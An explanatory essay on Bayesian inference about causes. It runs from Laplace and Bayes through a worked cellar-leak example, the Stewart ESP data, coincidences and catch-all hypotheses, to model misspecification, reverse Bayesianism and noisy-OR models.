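# Working out which cause produced an event when many could have: Bayesian reasoning, the case for it and its limits

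## The rule for reasoning from effects to causes

Bayesian reasoning about causes is a way of working out how probable each possible cause of an event is, once the event has happened. People need it when several causes could have produced the same evidence, such as a symptom that many diseases share or wreckage that several faults could explain. Its central tool is Bayes' rule, a short theorem of probability theory from the second half of the eighteenth century. Philosophers and statisticians accept the theorem but disagree about how far a person's beliefs should follow it, and it can be hard to apply to messy cases.

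Here is an example with invented numbers. A householder finds a puddle on the cellar floor one morning. Rain may have seeped through the wall, or a pipe or the boiler may have leaked. The householder knows that exactly one of these happened overnight. Before seeing the puddle, they would have put the chances at 0.6 for rain, 0.3 for a pipe and 0.1 for the boiler, based on the weather and the age of the house. Each cause leaves a puddle half the time, because the water often drains away before morning. How probable is each cause now?

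### Laplace's problem and Bayes' rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put this kind of question in general form in a 1774 memoir on the probability of causes. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls it the first widely read presentation of "inverse probability", the old name for reasoning from events back to causes. The memoir describes such problems as ones where "the event is known and the cause is unknown" (quoted in English in Kuusela 2012, *Laplace*). Laplace used the example of an urn of white and black tickets. Someone who knows the mix can work out the chance of drawing a white ticket. In the inverse problem, someone draws a white ticket from an urn whose mix is unknown and wants the probability that the mix is some particular ratio.

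Laplace's answer was that the probability of each cause, given the event, is proportional to the probability of the event given that cause. Dividing each of the latter probabilities by their sum gives the probabilities of the causes. As Kuusela points out, Laplace did not prove this principle but presented it as close to self-evident, and at first it did not account for how probable the causes were beforehand. In effect, it treated them all as equally probable. Laplace proved the general version only in 1814.

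The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman who worked out a special case before Laplace did. After Bayes died, his friend Richard Price found *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* among his papers, and the Royal Society heard it in December 1763. Laplace seems not to have known of it. In *A History of the Mathematical Theory of Probability* (1865), Todhunter reasonably credits Bayes with beginning the investigation and Laplace with stating the general principle.

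The general version takes only a few lines to derive. Write P(C) for the probability of a cause C before the evidence comes in, and P(E | C) for the probability of the evidence E if C was at work. There are two ways to compute the probability that C was at work and E occurred. One starts from the cause and gives P(C) × P(E | C). The other starts from the evidence and gives P(E) × P(C | E), where P(C | E) is the probability of the cause once E has come to light. Both products describe the same joint event, so they must be equal, and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' rule:

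P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / P(E)

P(C) is called the prior probability of the cause, P(E | C) the likelihood, and P(C | E) the posterior probability. The divisor P(E) is the total probability of the evidence, found by multiplying prior by likelihood for every cause on the list and adding the results. This works only if the list is exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of the causes on it is true. If two causes could both be true, the sum would count some cases twice. If the true cause were missing, the sum would leave cases out, and the posterior probabilities of the wrong causes would still add up to 1.

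When all the priors are equal, they cancel, leaving Laplace's principle of 1774. Unequal priors can change the answer. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), imagines an urn with two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. The urn must hold either two white balls, which make this result certain, or one of each colour, which give it a probability of 1/4. With equal priors, the posterior is 4/5 for the white pair and 1/5 for the mixed pair. But if whoever filled the urn tossed a coin to choose each ball's colour, a mixed pair is twice as probable beforehand as a white pair, because it can come about in two ways. The posteriors are then 2/3 for the white pair and 1/3 for the mixed pair.

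In the same book, Laplace did allow for causes that are unequally probable at the outset, by multiplying each likelihood by the prior. In Bayes's own problem, a ball rolls at random across a table, which justifies treating every resting place as equally probable. Todhunter complained that later users of the theorem had often assumed equal priors without adequate grounds.

A second form of the rule is handier for comparing two hypotheses. Divide the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for the other, and P(E) drops out:

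posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of the other. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under the first hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the second, and it measures how strongly the evidence favours the first. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009), Pearl describes the prior odds as the predictive support a hypothesis gets from background knowledge, and the likelihood ratio as the diagnostic support it gets from the observation.

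Pearl also explains why using likelihoods is useful. Someone at the next table in a casino calls out "twelve", and a listener wonders whether the game is dice or roulette. Hardly anyone could judge directly how probable dice are, given a twelve. But anyone who knows the equipment can say that two dice give a twelve one time in 36 and a roulette wheel one time in 38, and a count of the tables supplies the prior. Knowledge of how causes work tends to run from cause to effect and to stay much the same from one case to the next.

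### What the puddle shows, and what the gauge adds

The puddle in the cellar has a likelihood of 0.5 under every cause. Multiplying each prior by that likelihood gives 0.30 for rain, 0.15 for the pipe and 0.05 for the boiler. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same probabilities the householder started with. The puddle therefore doesn't support a householder's suspicion of the boiler, because rain and the pipe would explain it equally well. If each cause produced a puddle only one time in a thousand, the event would be far more surprising, but the probabilities of the three causes would still not change.

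Next the householder checks the pressure gauge on the heating system and finds it low. The likelihood of a low reading is 0.1 if rain caused the puddle, since the low pressure would then be a coincidence. It is 0.4 if a pipe is leaking, since only some of the pipes belong to the heating circuit, and 0.8 if the boiler is leaking. The posteriors from the puddle now serve as the priors for the gauge reading.

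| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of puddle | After the puddle | Likelihood of low gauge | Product | After the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Pipe | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Boiler | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The low reading moves rain from clearly the most probable cause to the least probable. The pipe is now the most probable, even though a low reading was twice as likely if the boiler was the cause, because the boiler's prior probability was a third of the pipe's. In odds form, the odds of the boiler against the pipe started at 1 to 3, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives 2 to 3. With equal priors, as in Laplace's first version, the boiler would have been much more probable than the pipe, at 0.62 against 0.31. A normal reading would also have been evidence. Its likelihoods are 0.9 for rain, 0.6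 for the pipe and 0.2 for the boiler, so it would have raised the probability of rain to 0.73.

So evidence helps distinguish between two causes only if they give it different probabilities, and the ratio of those probabilities determines how much it helps. In Pearl's casino the ratio is 38 to 36 in favour of dice, so a listener who began at even odds would end up only about 51 per cent confident that the call came from a dice game. A call of "twenty-five" would have ruled out dice, since two dice cannot produce it.

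The same principle applies when evidence rules out a cause. If a neighbour swears that the night was dry, the probability of rain drops to zero, and the other two causes rise to 0.6 and 0.4, keeping their ratio of 3 to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats preserving such ratios as the essence of updating on evidence, because a fact that is certain under both of two possibilities doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who thought one was twice as probable as the other should still think so after learning the fact.

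In an example from Laplace, by contrast, the possible causes give the event very different probabilities. Letters lie on a table in the order CONSTANTINOPLE, and everyone concludes that somebody arranged them. Chance would produce this order with the same tiny probability as any other, but a person arranging the letters is far more likely to spell a word in use than to lay out a particular piece of nonsense. Laplace remarks that if no language had the word, nobody would suspect that someone had arranged the letters.

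### Probabilities as states of knowledge

It seems odd to say that the puddle has a 0.46 probability of having come from a pipe, since the water has already come from one place. The event will not repeat, so we cannot count how often a pipe was the cause across many identical mornings. Someone who reserves "probability" for long-run frequencies will say that the number has no meaning here.

Laplace thought that a probability describes what the person making the judgement knows. He was a determinist who held that natural law fixes the path of a single molecule of air as strictly as the orbit of a planet, and that the difference between them comes from our ignorance. In such a world, an event is "probable only relatively to us", as he wrote in *Mémoire sur les probabilités* in 1778. The *Philosophical Essay* gives the example of three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. For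 a person who knows only that much, the probability that a ball from the third urn will be black is one third. It is one half for a person who also knows that the first urn holds white balls, and certainty for a person who knows that the first two do. All three people are judging the same urns, and none of them has made a mistake.

However, a probability of one half cannot always be treated like a coin toss. In the 1778 memoir Laplace considers two players of unknown skill. Each has an even chance of winning the first game, since nothing indicates who is stronger, but the chance that a given player wins the first two games need not be a quarter. If the stronger player wins three games in four, the chance is the average of 9/16 and 1/16, which is 5/16. The first win is evidence about a hidden cause, the players' relative skill. It raises the probability that the winner is the stronger player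 to 3/4, and so raises the winner's chance of winning again to 5/8.

Determinism is also compatible with likelihoods below one. In the models that Pearl prefers, causes and unobserved background conditions together fully determine each effect. Whether a leaking pipe leaves a puddle depends on conditions such as the state of the drain and the size of the crack, and the likelihood of 0.5 reflects ignorance of those conditions.

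The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued for Laplace's interpretation more forcefully than anyone else in the twentieth century. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), he calls treating one's own uncertainty as a property of the things themselves the "mind projection fallacy". On this account, a conditional probability expresses an inference, and an inference can go from effect to cause. If an urn holds a single red ball and someone draws two balls without replacing them, learning that the second was red makes it certain that the first was not, even though the second draw had no effect on the first. The posterior for the leaking pipe works in the same way, since the low gauge did not make the pipe leak but is a reason to think that the pipe leaked. Jaynes conceded that the idea was still foreign to orthodox teaching in statistics, and whether a rational person must reason by these rules needs a separate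 argument.

### Drawing the causes

Probabilities alone do not show what causes what, so it helps to write the causal assumptions down separately. A causal diagram does this with variables and arrows between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an arrow from one variable to another means the first is a direct cause of the second, meaning its influence does not pass through any other variable in the diagram. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the diagram includes. In the usual kind of diagram, no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

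*Probabilistic Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a barometer as a standard example. Falling air pressure causes both the drop in the mercury and the storm that follows, so the causal diagram has an arrow from air pressure to each and none between them. Storms follow the drop reliably enough that it might be mistaken for their cause. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but holding the mercury up by hand would not prevent one.

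The cellar example has the same structure. The three causes exclude one another, so they form a single variable, the source of the water, with three possible values. Arrows run from it to the puddle and to the gauge. The lack of an arrow between the puddle and the gauge represents an unstated assumption that the calculation relied on, that once the source is fixed, the puddle doesn't change the probability of a low reading. If water on the floor could short out the gauge, that assumption would fail, and the figures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 would need replacing with ones that take the puddle into account.

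Real cases are seldom this neat. In Pearl's best-known diagram, the season influences both the rain and a garden sprinkler, and either can wet the pavement. The rain and the sprinkler need separate variables because both can occur on the same day. In a real cellar, too, rain and a leaking pipe can come on the same night, a cold snap can crack both the pipe and the boiler, and two gauges can take their readings from one faulty sensor. When causes occur together, interact or share evidence, the likelihoods are harder to state and the calculations are longer, but the rule stays the same, and someone with the right diagram and enough patience can still apply it.

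Chaos poses a different problem, because tiny differences in the starting state of a chaotic system grow exponentially until they decide the outcome. The householder may settle on rain and then wonder why the storm broke over this street and not over the next town. The cause may be a disturbance of the air days earlier, too slight for any instrument to register. Countless other slight disturbances were possible, and as far as anyone can calculate, each would have made last night's weather about equally likely, so the evidence does very little to show which one occurred.

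## Listing the possible causes and checking the list

Leaving a cause off the list makes every other cause look more probable than it should. If the missing cause would have had a posterior probability of q, the omission multiplies each of the other posteriors by 1/(1 − q). In the cellar, the boiler had a posterior of 0.31 after the low gauge reading. A householder who forgot about the boiler would end up with 0.33 for rain and 0.67 for the pipe, each about 1.44 times what it should be. The ratio of rain to pipe would still be 1 to 2.

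The q in the formula is the missing cause's probability given the evidence. If hardly anything else could explain the evidence, q can be large even when the cause's prior is tiny, so a tiny prior alone doesn't make a cause safe to ignore.

Most of the entries on a list of possible causes come from background knowledge of how things work. Griffiths (2004), in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, gives the example of the astronomer Edmond Halley, who noticed in 1695 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken very similar paths, about 76 years apart. Halley used Newton's physics to identify two possibilities. Either three comets had each passed once on a parabola, or one comet was orbiting on an ellipse and had passed three times. Someone without the physics would have had little reason to put the single comet on the list.

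Dividing the possible causes into one group and everything outside it helps to prevent gaps in the list. The water in the cellar came from either inside the house or outside it, and the householder can then divide each of those groups again. It also helps to ask how the report of an event came about, since someone may mistakenly or dishonestly report an event that never happened.

### Mrs Stewart's guesses

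In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* in his book *Probability Theory* (2003), Jaynes discussed a list that left out such causes. Soal and Bateman reported in 1954 on an extrasensory perception experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time by luck alone. Over 37,100 trials, luck would give about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 77. According to their report, she made 9,410. That is a success rate of only 25.4 per cent, but it is 25.8 standard deviations above the average expected from luck. The probability of getting exactly that score by luck is about 10⁻¹³⁹.

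Now suppose that Mrs Stewart was telepathic to just the degree that would make her right 25.4 per cent of the time. The probability of exactly 9,410 correct guesses would then be about 0.005, the highest that any fixed success rate can give. If luck and telepathy are the only causes on the list, the likelihood ratio favours telepathy by about 10¹³⁶ to 1. Jaynes gave extrasensory perception a prior of about one in ten billion, but with a ratio this large even he would have had to become almost certain of it.

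Jaynes remained unconvinced because several other things could have produced the report. Someone might have made mistakes in the records or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days. She might have been cheating with a small mirror for fun, or somebody might have made up the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and thinks perhaps a hundred such hypotheses are worth considering. Diaconis (1978), writing on the statistics of such experiments, says their common problems include cheating by subjects, unconscious sensory cues and multiple end points (several outcomes that could each count as a success). These problems are seldom visible in published records, and it has often taken a skilled observer in the room to find them.

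The table below uses invented priors, lists honest error and deliberate deception separately, and assumes that each, if it occurred, would be as likely as telepathy to produce the reported score.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck alone | about 0.99 | about 10⁻¹³⁹ | practically 0 |
| Honest error | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.80 |
| Deliberate deception | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
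| Telepathy | 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

The score all but rules out luck, and its probability passes to the other three causes in proportion to their priors. Each becomes about a hundred times more probable. Telepathy rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, while error and deception together rise from 1 per cent to 99.99 per cent. Further guesses with the same success rate would barely change these figures, because luck has almost no probability left to lose. Leaving error and deception off the list would make q 0.9999 and multiply the probability of telepathy by 10,000, making it practically certain.

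The likelihoods of 0.005 are generous, since nobody predicted a success rate of 25.4 per cent in advance. If telepathy could produce any rate from 20 to 100 per cent, its probability is spread over nearly 30,000 possible scores, and the likelihood of this one falls to about 0.00003. The same is true of cheating. A cheat might have aimed for a more impressive rate than 25 per cent, but this score would have to be 10,000 times less probable under error and deception than under telepathy to make the two explanations equally probable.

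According to Jaynes, an experiment could persuade a sceptic if its controls were good enough to bring the total prior for every kind of deception below the prior for telepathy. With the numbers in the table, that means cutting it from one in a hundred to less than one in a million. Jaynes admits that this reasoning can lead people to reject surprising claims that are true. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, and they changed their minds only after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and G. L. Bretthorst improved the resolution of a method of signal analysis by orders of magnitude. They won over other researchers by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could test the method on data they chose themselves.

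### How much chance can explain

People often underrate luck as an explanation, although it failed badly for Mrs Stewart's score. They work out how improbable it was that this event would happen to this person, and overlook that the same kind of thing could have happened to many other people or at many other times.

*Methods for Studying Coincidences* (Diaconis and Mosteller, 1989) discusses a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. A newspaper put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is the correct probability that someone who buys one ticket for each of two particular draws will win both. But millions of Americans buy lottery tickets, often several at a time and for years. Two statisticians at Purdue University calculated a better than even chance that someone in the United States would win twice within seven years. The expected number of coincidences is the number of opportunities multiplied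 by the probability of each. If something happens to one person in a million each day, it should happen about 250 times a day in a country of 250 million people.

In *The Mathematics of Coincidence*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2024) calculates how likely a rare event is to happen at least once when it has many opportunities. If a one-in-n event has n independent opportunities, the probability that it never happens is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 0.37 for any large n. So it happens at least once about 63 per cent of the time. Hart guesses that people have about one opportunity an hour for a one-in-a-million coincidence. At that rate, someone who lives for 720,000 hours has a slightly better than even chance of experiencing one.

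The number of opportunities for a coincidence can grow faster than people expect. A room of 23 people contains 253 pairs, enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. *A Double Birthday Paradox in the Study of Coincidences* (2024) treats some coincidences in data as matches of this kind.

These calculations also go wrong if they treat everyone as average. Hart gives the example of Roy Sullivan, who survived seven lightning strikes. Squaring the average American's lifetime chance of being struck, about 1 in 15,300, gives roughly 1 in 234 million for two strikes. That figure doesn't fit Sullivan, a park ranger in Virginia who spent far more time than most people outdoors in places with thunderstorms. As with Laplace's two players of unknown skill, a first result can reveal a hidden cause that makes a second more probable.

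An event's improbability under chance does not settle whether chance caused it, as with Laplace's letters spelling CONSTANTINOPLE. The New York lottery drew 9-1-1 on September 11, 2002, and people found it uncanny, although 7-2-3 would have been just as improbable. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, argue that a coincidence is an event that supports some alternative to the causal theory a person favours, but not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior. If the alternative had a higher prior, or the event supported it more strongly, people would treat the event as evidence and act on it.

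Griffiths's earlier work gives two cases with identical data. A friend who claims to have psychic powers concentrates on a coin, and it lands heads eight times in a row. In a laboratory, scientists inject female rats with a chemical that may affect the sex of their young, and the first eight born are male. Suppose that under the alternative to chance, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The likelihood ratio against chance, for N successes in n trials, is then

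2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, N)]

where C(n, N) is the number of different orders in which N successes can occur among n trials. For eight out of eight it is 256/9, or about 28, for both the coin and the rats.

Griffiths tested 101 Stanford undergraduates to find out what priors people bring to such cases. The students saw the results of 100 coin tosses or 100 births, ranging from 47 heads or males to 99. Some rated how likely a real effect was, and others said whether each result was just a coincidence or compelling evidence. The priors that best fitted the answers about coincidence had a median of 0.23 for the drug and 0.0004 for psychic powers. With those priors, eight males in a row raise the probability that the drug works to 0.89, while eight heads in a row raise the probability of psychic powers to only 0.01. Sixteen heads in a row would raise the probability of psychic powers to 0.61.

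The students also treated 87 heads much like 63 males. This is odd, because the formula gives a ratio of less than 4 to 1 for 63 successes but more than a trillion to 1 for 87, which is enough to overwhelm a prior of 0.0004. Griffiths notes that the students' ratings were less extreme than the model's. The students may also have suspected a trick or a bad record, as Jaynes did with Mrs Stewart, and the model includes neither possibility.

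Griffiths and Tenenbaum compare two patterns on maps of London. In 1854 the physician John Snow found that cholera deaths clustered around a water pump on Broad Street, and he was right that infected water spread the disease. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters, especially on poorer districts. R. D. Clarke, who worked for an insurance company, later divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and counted how many of 537 bombs had fallen in each. The counts matched those expected from random scattering, which leaves some squares with several bombs and others with none.

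### Causes nobody has thought of

Any list of causes becomes exhaustive if we add the hypothesis that the cause is something not on it. Philosophers call this hypothesis the catch-all. Past cases can suggest its prior probability. If one in twenty of the wet cellars in a plumber's records had a source that nobody suspected at first, 0.05 is a reasonable figure.

The likelihood under the catch-all is much harder to estimate, as the philosopher Abner Shimony pointed out in the essay *Scientific Inference* (1970). A leaking boiler makes a low gauge reading probable, but "something else" has no definite implications for the gauge. That likelihood is an average over all the unlisted causes, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can calculate it for causes nobody has thought of.

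We can still set limits on the catch-all's posterior. Let c be the probability of the catch-all before the evidence, and let S be the sum of prior times likelihood over the listed causes. Since the catch-all's likelihood is between 0 and 1, its posterior is between 0 and c/(c + S). Suppose the householder gives the catch-all a probability of 0.05 after seeing the puddle and scales down the probabilities of the other three causes to make room. After the low gauge reading, the catch-all has a posterior of at most 0.17 and the pipe has one between 0.38 and 0.46, so the pipe is still the most probable cause. But if the listed causes had made the evidence so improbable that S was one in a million, the upper limit for the catch-all would be 0.99998, which rules out almost nothing.

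The ratio between two listed causes does not depend on the catch-all, so the householder can always compare the pipe with the boiler. How confident to be in the pipe overall is another matter. (In models where several causes can act at once, a leak probability covers effects that occur without any of the listed causes.)

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks that scientists have badly underrated the catch-all in fundamental science. In *Chasing Duhem*, he traces the problem to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether light had to be either a swarm of projectiles or a wave in some medium. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory was among the candidates. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they knew when nobody had yet thought of others that would have fitted the evidence as well, and that later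 scientists accepted some of those others. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) points out that this inference draws on every field and every period of science.

According to Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, the philosopher Juha Saatsi doubts that the argument is new. Philosophers had already argued, in the pessimistic induction, that present theories will probably fail because past ones did. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, denies that unconceived alternatives are the most important challenge to believing in scientific theories. Neither objection gives much reason to lower the probability of the catch-all, since an argument can be right without being new or the most important.

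Ruhmkorff raises a more relevant objection in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), arguing that the historical record does not show that any particular field still has plausible alternatives that nobody has thought of. A failure rate for science as a whole may be a poor guide to a field where researchers have searched hard for a century. Ruhmkorff still accepts that those who believe the best theories need to provide some evidence that no plausible alternatives remain, and thinks science may eventually supply it.

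Stanford applies the argument only to a narrow range of scientific beliefs and accepts that elimination often works well in everyday life. Plumbers have seen thousands of cellars and found out what was wrong with most of them, but nobody has a comparable record of fundamental theories of matter that were later confirmed to be true.

### When every listed cause is wrong

Someone who leaves out the catch-all can become certain of a falsehood. Suppose that a person tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and considers only two hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.5: that the probability of heads is 0.4, and that it is 0.6. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

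log odds of 0.6 against 0.4 = (heads − tails) × ln 1.5

In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, heads minus tails averages zero, with a standard deviation of 100, the square root of the number of tosses. Since ln 1.5 is about 0.405, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 40. A result of 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails is ordinary, yet it gives odds of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, in favour of a 0.6 chance of heads over a 0.4 chance. With 4,950 heads, the odds would favour 0.4 by the same amount.

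Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this the fair-coin paradox. They calculate that the posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only about 9 per cent of experiments after 10,000 tosses, and in fewer than 1 per cent after a million. More data makes the problem worse because the log odds tend to move further from zero as tosses accumulate, even though the two hypotheses are equally wrong. Log odds of 5 or −5 are already enough for near certainty.

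A predictive check shows that both hypotheses fit the data badly. It compares the data with the predictions of one hypothesis at a time, regardless of how well the others fit. If the probability of heads were 0.6, we would expect about 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 49. The observed count of 5,050 is 19 standard deviations too low. For a probability of 0.4, it is 21 standard deviations too high. Bayes' rule correctly showed that one hypothesis fit much better than the other, but the posterior doesn't show how badly both fit.

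A predictive check can show that a hypothesis fits badly, but it cannot reveal a missing cause that would fit as well as the hypothesis being checked. In Mrs Stewart's case, luck fails the check by 26 standard deviations, but telepathy with a success rate of 25.4 per cent passes perfectly. Someone who had listed only luck and telepathy would therefore find nothing wrong with telepathy. The result also depends on which feature of the data one checks. If the coin had strictly alternated between heads and tails, a check on the number of heads would have found nothing wrong.

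The trouble can arise even when one hypothesis is less wrong than the other. Yang and Zhu measure wrongness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount per observation by which the log likelihood under the truth exceeds that under the model at its best. If the choice is between 0.42 and 0.6, then 0.42 is closer to the truth and must win in the end. But after 1,000 tosses, 0.6 still has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of experiments, and that share stays above 1 per cent for more than 11,000 tosses. This happens only when the truth lies between the two options, so if they are 0.4 and 0.42, the better one dominates.

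Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods often give suspiciously high posteriors to evolutionary trees. Biologists use these methods to work out from DNA which species share a recent ancestor. The first such analysis, of five ape species, gave a sensible tree a posterior of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Biologists have since found extremely high posteriors for conflicting trees, at most one of which can be right, for example when they analysed both the DNA of a set of genes and the proteins those genes encode.

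To calculate a likelihood for a tree, biologists also need a model of how DNA changes along its branches, and every such model is a simplification, so every tree on the list comes with false assumptions. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA for four species whose lineages had all split at the same moment, so none of the three possible ways of pairing them was right. In the simulation some positions changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed that all changed at the same rate. As their theory predicts, the posterior tends towards certainty in one pairing as the data grow, and the favoured pairing varies from dataset to dataset.

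They then made one pairing true by a small margin. With 10,000 positions, the true tree had a posterior below 1 per cent in a quarter of the simulated datasets, and a wrong tree had a posterior above 99 per cent in 16.6 per cent of them. With real DNA, nobody knows the true tree or exactly how the model is wrong, so it is hard to prove that errors in the model are what inflate the published figures. But the simulations produce the same kind of overconfidence with datasets of a size that biologists use.

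Yang and Zhu describe one defence of Bayesian reasoning, that the theory is sound and the user wrongly left the true model off the list. They are not satisfied with it, because biologists have spent decades improving their models and an inference method should not be so sensitive to the errors that remain. The obvious repair is to add the simultaneous split to the list, just as one could add a fair coin, but such splits may be biologically implausible, and the results become extremely sensitive to the prior assigned to them.

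Huggins and Miller, in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020), propose to average the posteriors from many artificial datasets, each made by drawing observations at random from the real one. For 5,050 heads, this would give 0.6 a probability of about 0.84. That is far less overconfident, though there is still no good reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.4. (Structural model error, a mismatch between a model's equations and the real system, raises similar problems for forecasting.)

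### Adding a cause late

Once somebody thinks of the fair coin, even a prior of one in a million would be enough, since 5,050 heads favour it over a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads by nearly 10⁸⁰ to 1. But Bayes' rule only revises the probabilities of hypotheses already on the list. It does not specify how much probability to give a new hypothesis or which of the others to take it from.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. A new possibility can take probability from the old ones, but the ratios between the old ones should stay the same. Suppose that after reading the gauge, the householder thinks of a burst water main in the street and gives it a probability of 0.1. The probabilities of the other causes each fall by a tenth, to 0.21 for rain, 0.42 for the pipe and 0.28 for the boiler. The rule is called "reverse" because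 ordinary Bayesian updating does the opposite. If the water company rules out a burst main, the householder returns to the earlier figures.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get. If the list includes a catch-all, that probability can come from it. Wenmackers and Romeijn, in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), describe two ways of staying open to new hypotheses. One is to keep a catch-all on the list but leave its probabilities unspecified. The other is to leave it out and treat every probability as conditional on the list in use.

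Adding a cause to the list sometimes makes it impossible to keep all the old ratios. The philosopher Anna Mahtani showed in 2021 that two descriptions can refer to the same possibility until a new possibility separates them. While rain was the only outside source on the list, "rain seeped in" and "the water came from outside" had the same probability. Once the burst main is on the list, the water can come from outside without any rain, so the probabilities of the two descriptions cannot both keep their old ratio to the pipe's.

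Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), also conclude that rationality does not always require preserving the ratios. If the householder realises for the first time that a gauge can stick, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this one has stuck at low, the reading becomes weaker evidence about the heating system. Redoing the calculation gives 0.34 for rain, 0.41 for the pipe and 0.25 for the boiler, so rain is now more likely than the boiler. That seems right, even though it does not preserve the ratios. Reverse Bayesianism is a reasonable default when the new possibility does not affect the relative probabilities of the old ones.

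Evidence can also be counted twice when it suggested the new cause. Looking at the puddle and the low gauge, the householder remembers that someone bled the radiators yesterday and may have left a valve open. An open valve would make the low reading certain. Suppose its prior would have been 0.02 before any of this, and that it leaves a puddle half the time, like the other causes. Its posterior is then 0.07. But a householder impressed by how well the valve fits the evidence may start with a prior of 0.3 and then multiply by the likelihood as well, which gives 0.62. The gauge reading has then been counted in both the prior and the likelihood.

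Data can support a hypothesis that they suggested, although some people conclude that they never should. How probable the valve makes the reading does not depend on when anyone thought of the valve. But the prior must reflect how plausible the hypothesis was without the data, which is especially hard to judge when someone has tailored the hypothesis to them. After ten tosses of a coin, for example, one could propose that fate had decreed exactly that sequence. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a fair coin. But fate could have decreed any of 1,023 other sequences. If all the sequences share the prior for fate equally, the small share cancels the large likelihood ratio, and fate as a whole is exactly as probable as it was before the tosses.

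It is hard to say what one would have thought before seeing the evidence, so fresh evidence helps. Halley proposed a single comet because of the pattern in the old records, so a critic could have objected that he was using the same pattern both to suggest the idea and to support it. But Halley also predicted that the comet would return around the end of 1758, and it came back that December.

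## Computing with causes that can act together

The householder with the puddle knew that exactly one thing had gone wrong overnight, but people rarely know that much. A patient, for example, can have both of the diseases a doctor suspects, or neither.

Bayes' rule still needs an exclusive and exhaustive list, but the entries can be combinations of causes. Two causes give four combinations, exactly one of which must be true: neither, only the first, only the second, or both. To find the probability that a particular cause acted, we add the probabilities of the combinations that include it.

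If the causes occur independently, multiplying their probabilities gives the prior of each combination. The likelihoods are harder to find. Someone may know how often burglars set off an alarm, but hardly anyone has records of burglaries during earthquakes. The number of combinations also doubles with each added cause, so ten causes have 1,024, and a large network may have too many for a computer to go through.

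### Noisy-OR and the leak

The noisy-OR model computes all the likelihoods from one number per cause, its strength, which is the probability that the cause would produce the effect on its own. The causes present act independently, and the effect fails to occur only if all of them fail to produce it. Two causes with strengths of 0.5 both fail with probability 0.25, so together they produce the effect with probability 0.75.

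Effects also occur when none of the listed causes is present. Provan (2013), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, calls the chance of this the leak probability and treats the leak like any other cause. It is always present and has a strength of its own. With a leak of l and strengths v₁, v₂ and so on for the causes present, the formula is

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − l) × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …

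The leak can operate alongside the listed causes, whereas the catch-all is true only if all of them are false. The leak is also easier to estimate. For example, the owner of an alarm can count how often it goes off for no apparent reason.

Noisy-OR is named after the logical operation OR, which returns "true" if at least one input is true. It becomes ordinary OR when every strength is 1 and the leak is 0 (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020, *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*).

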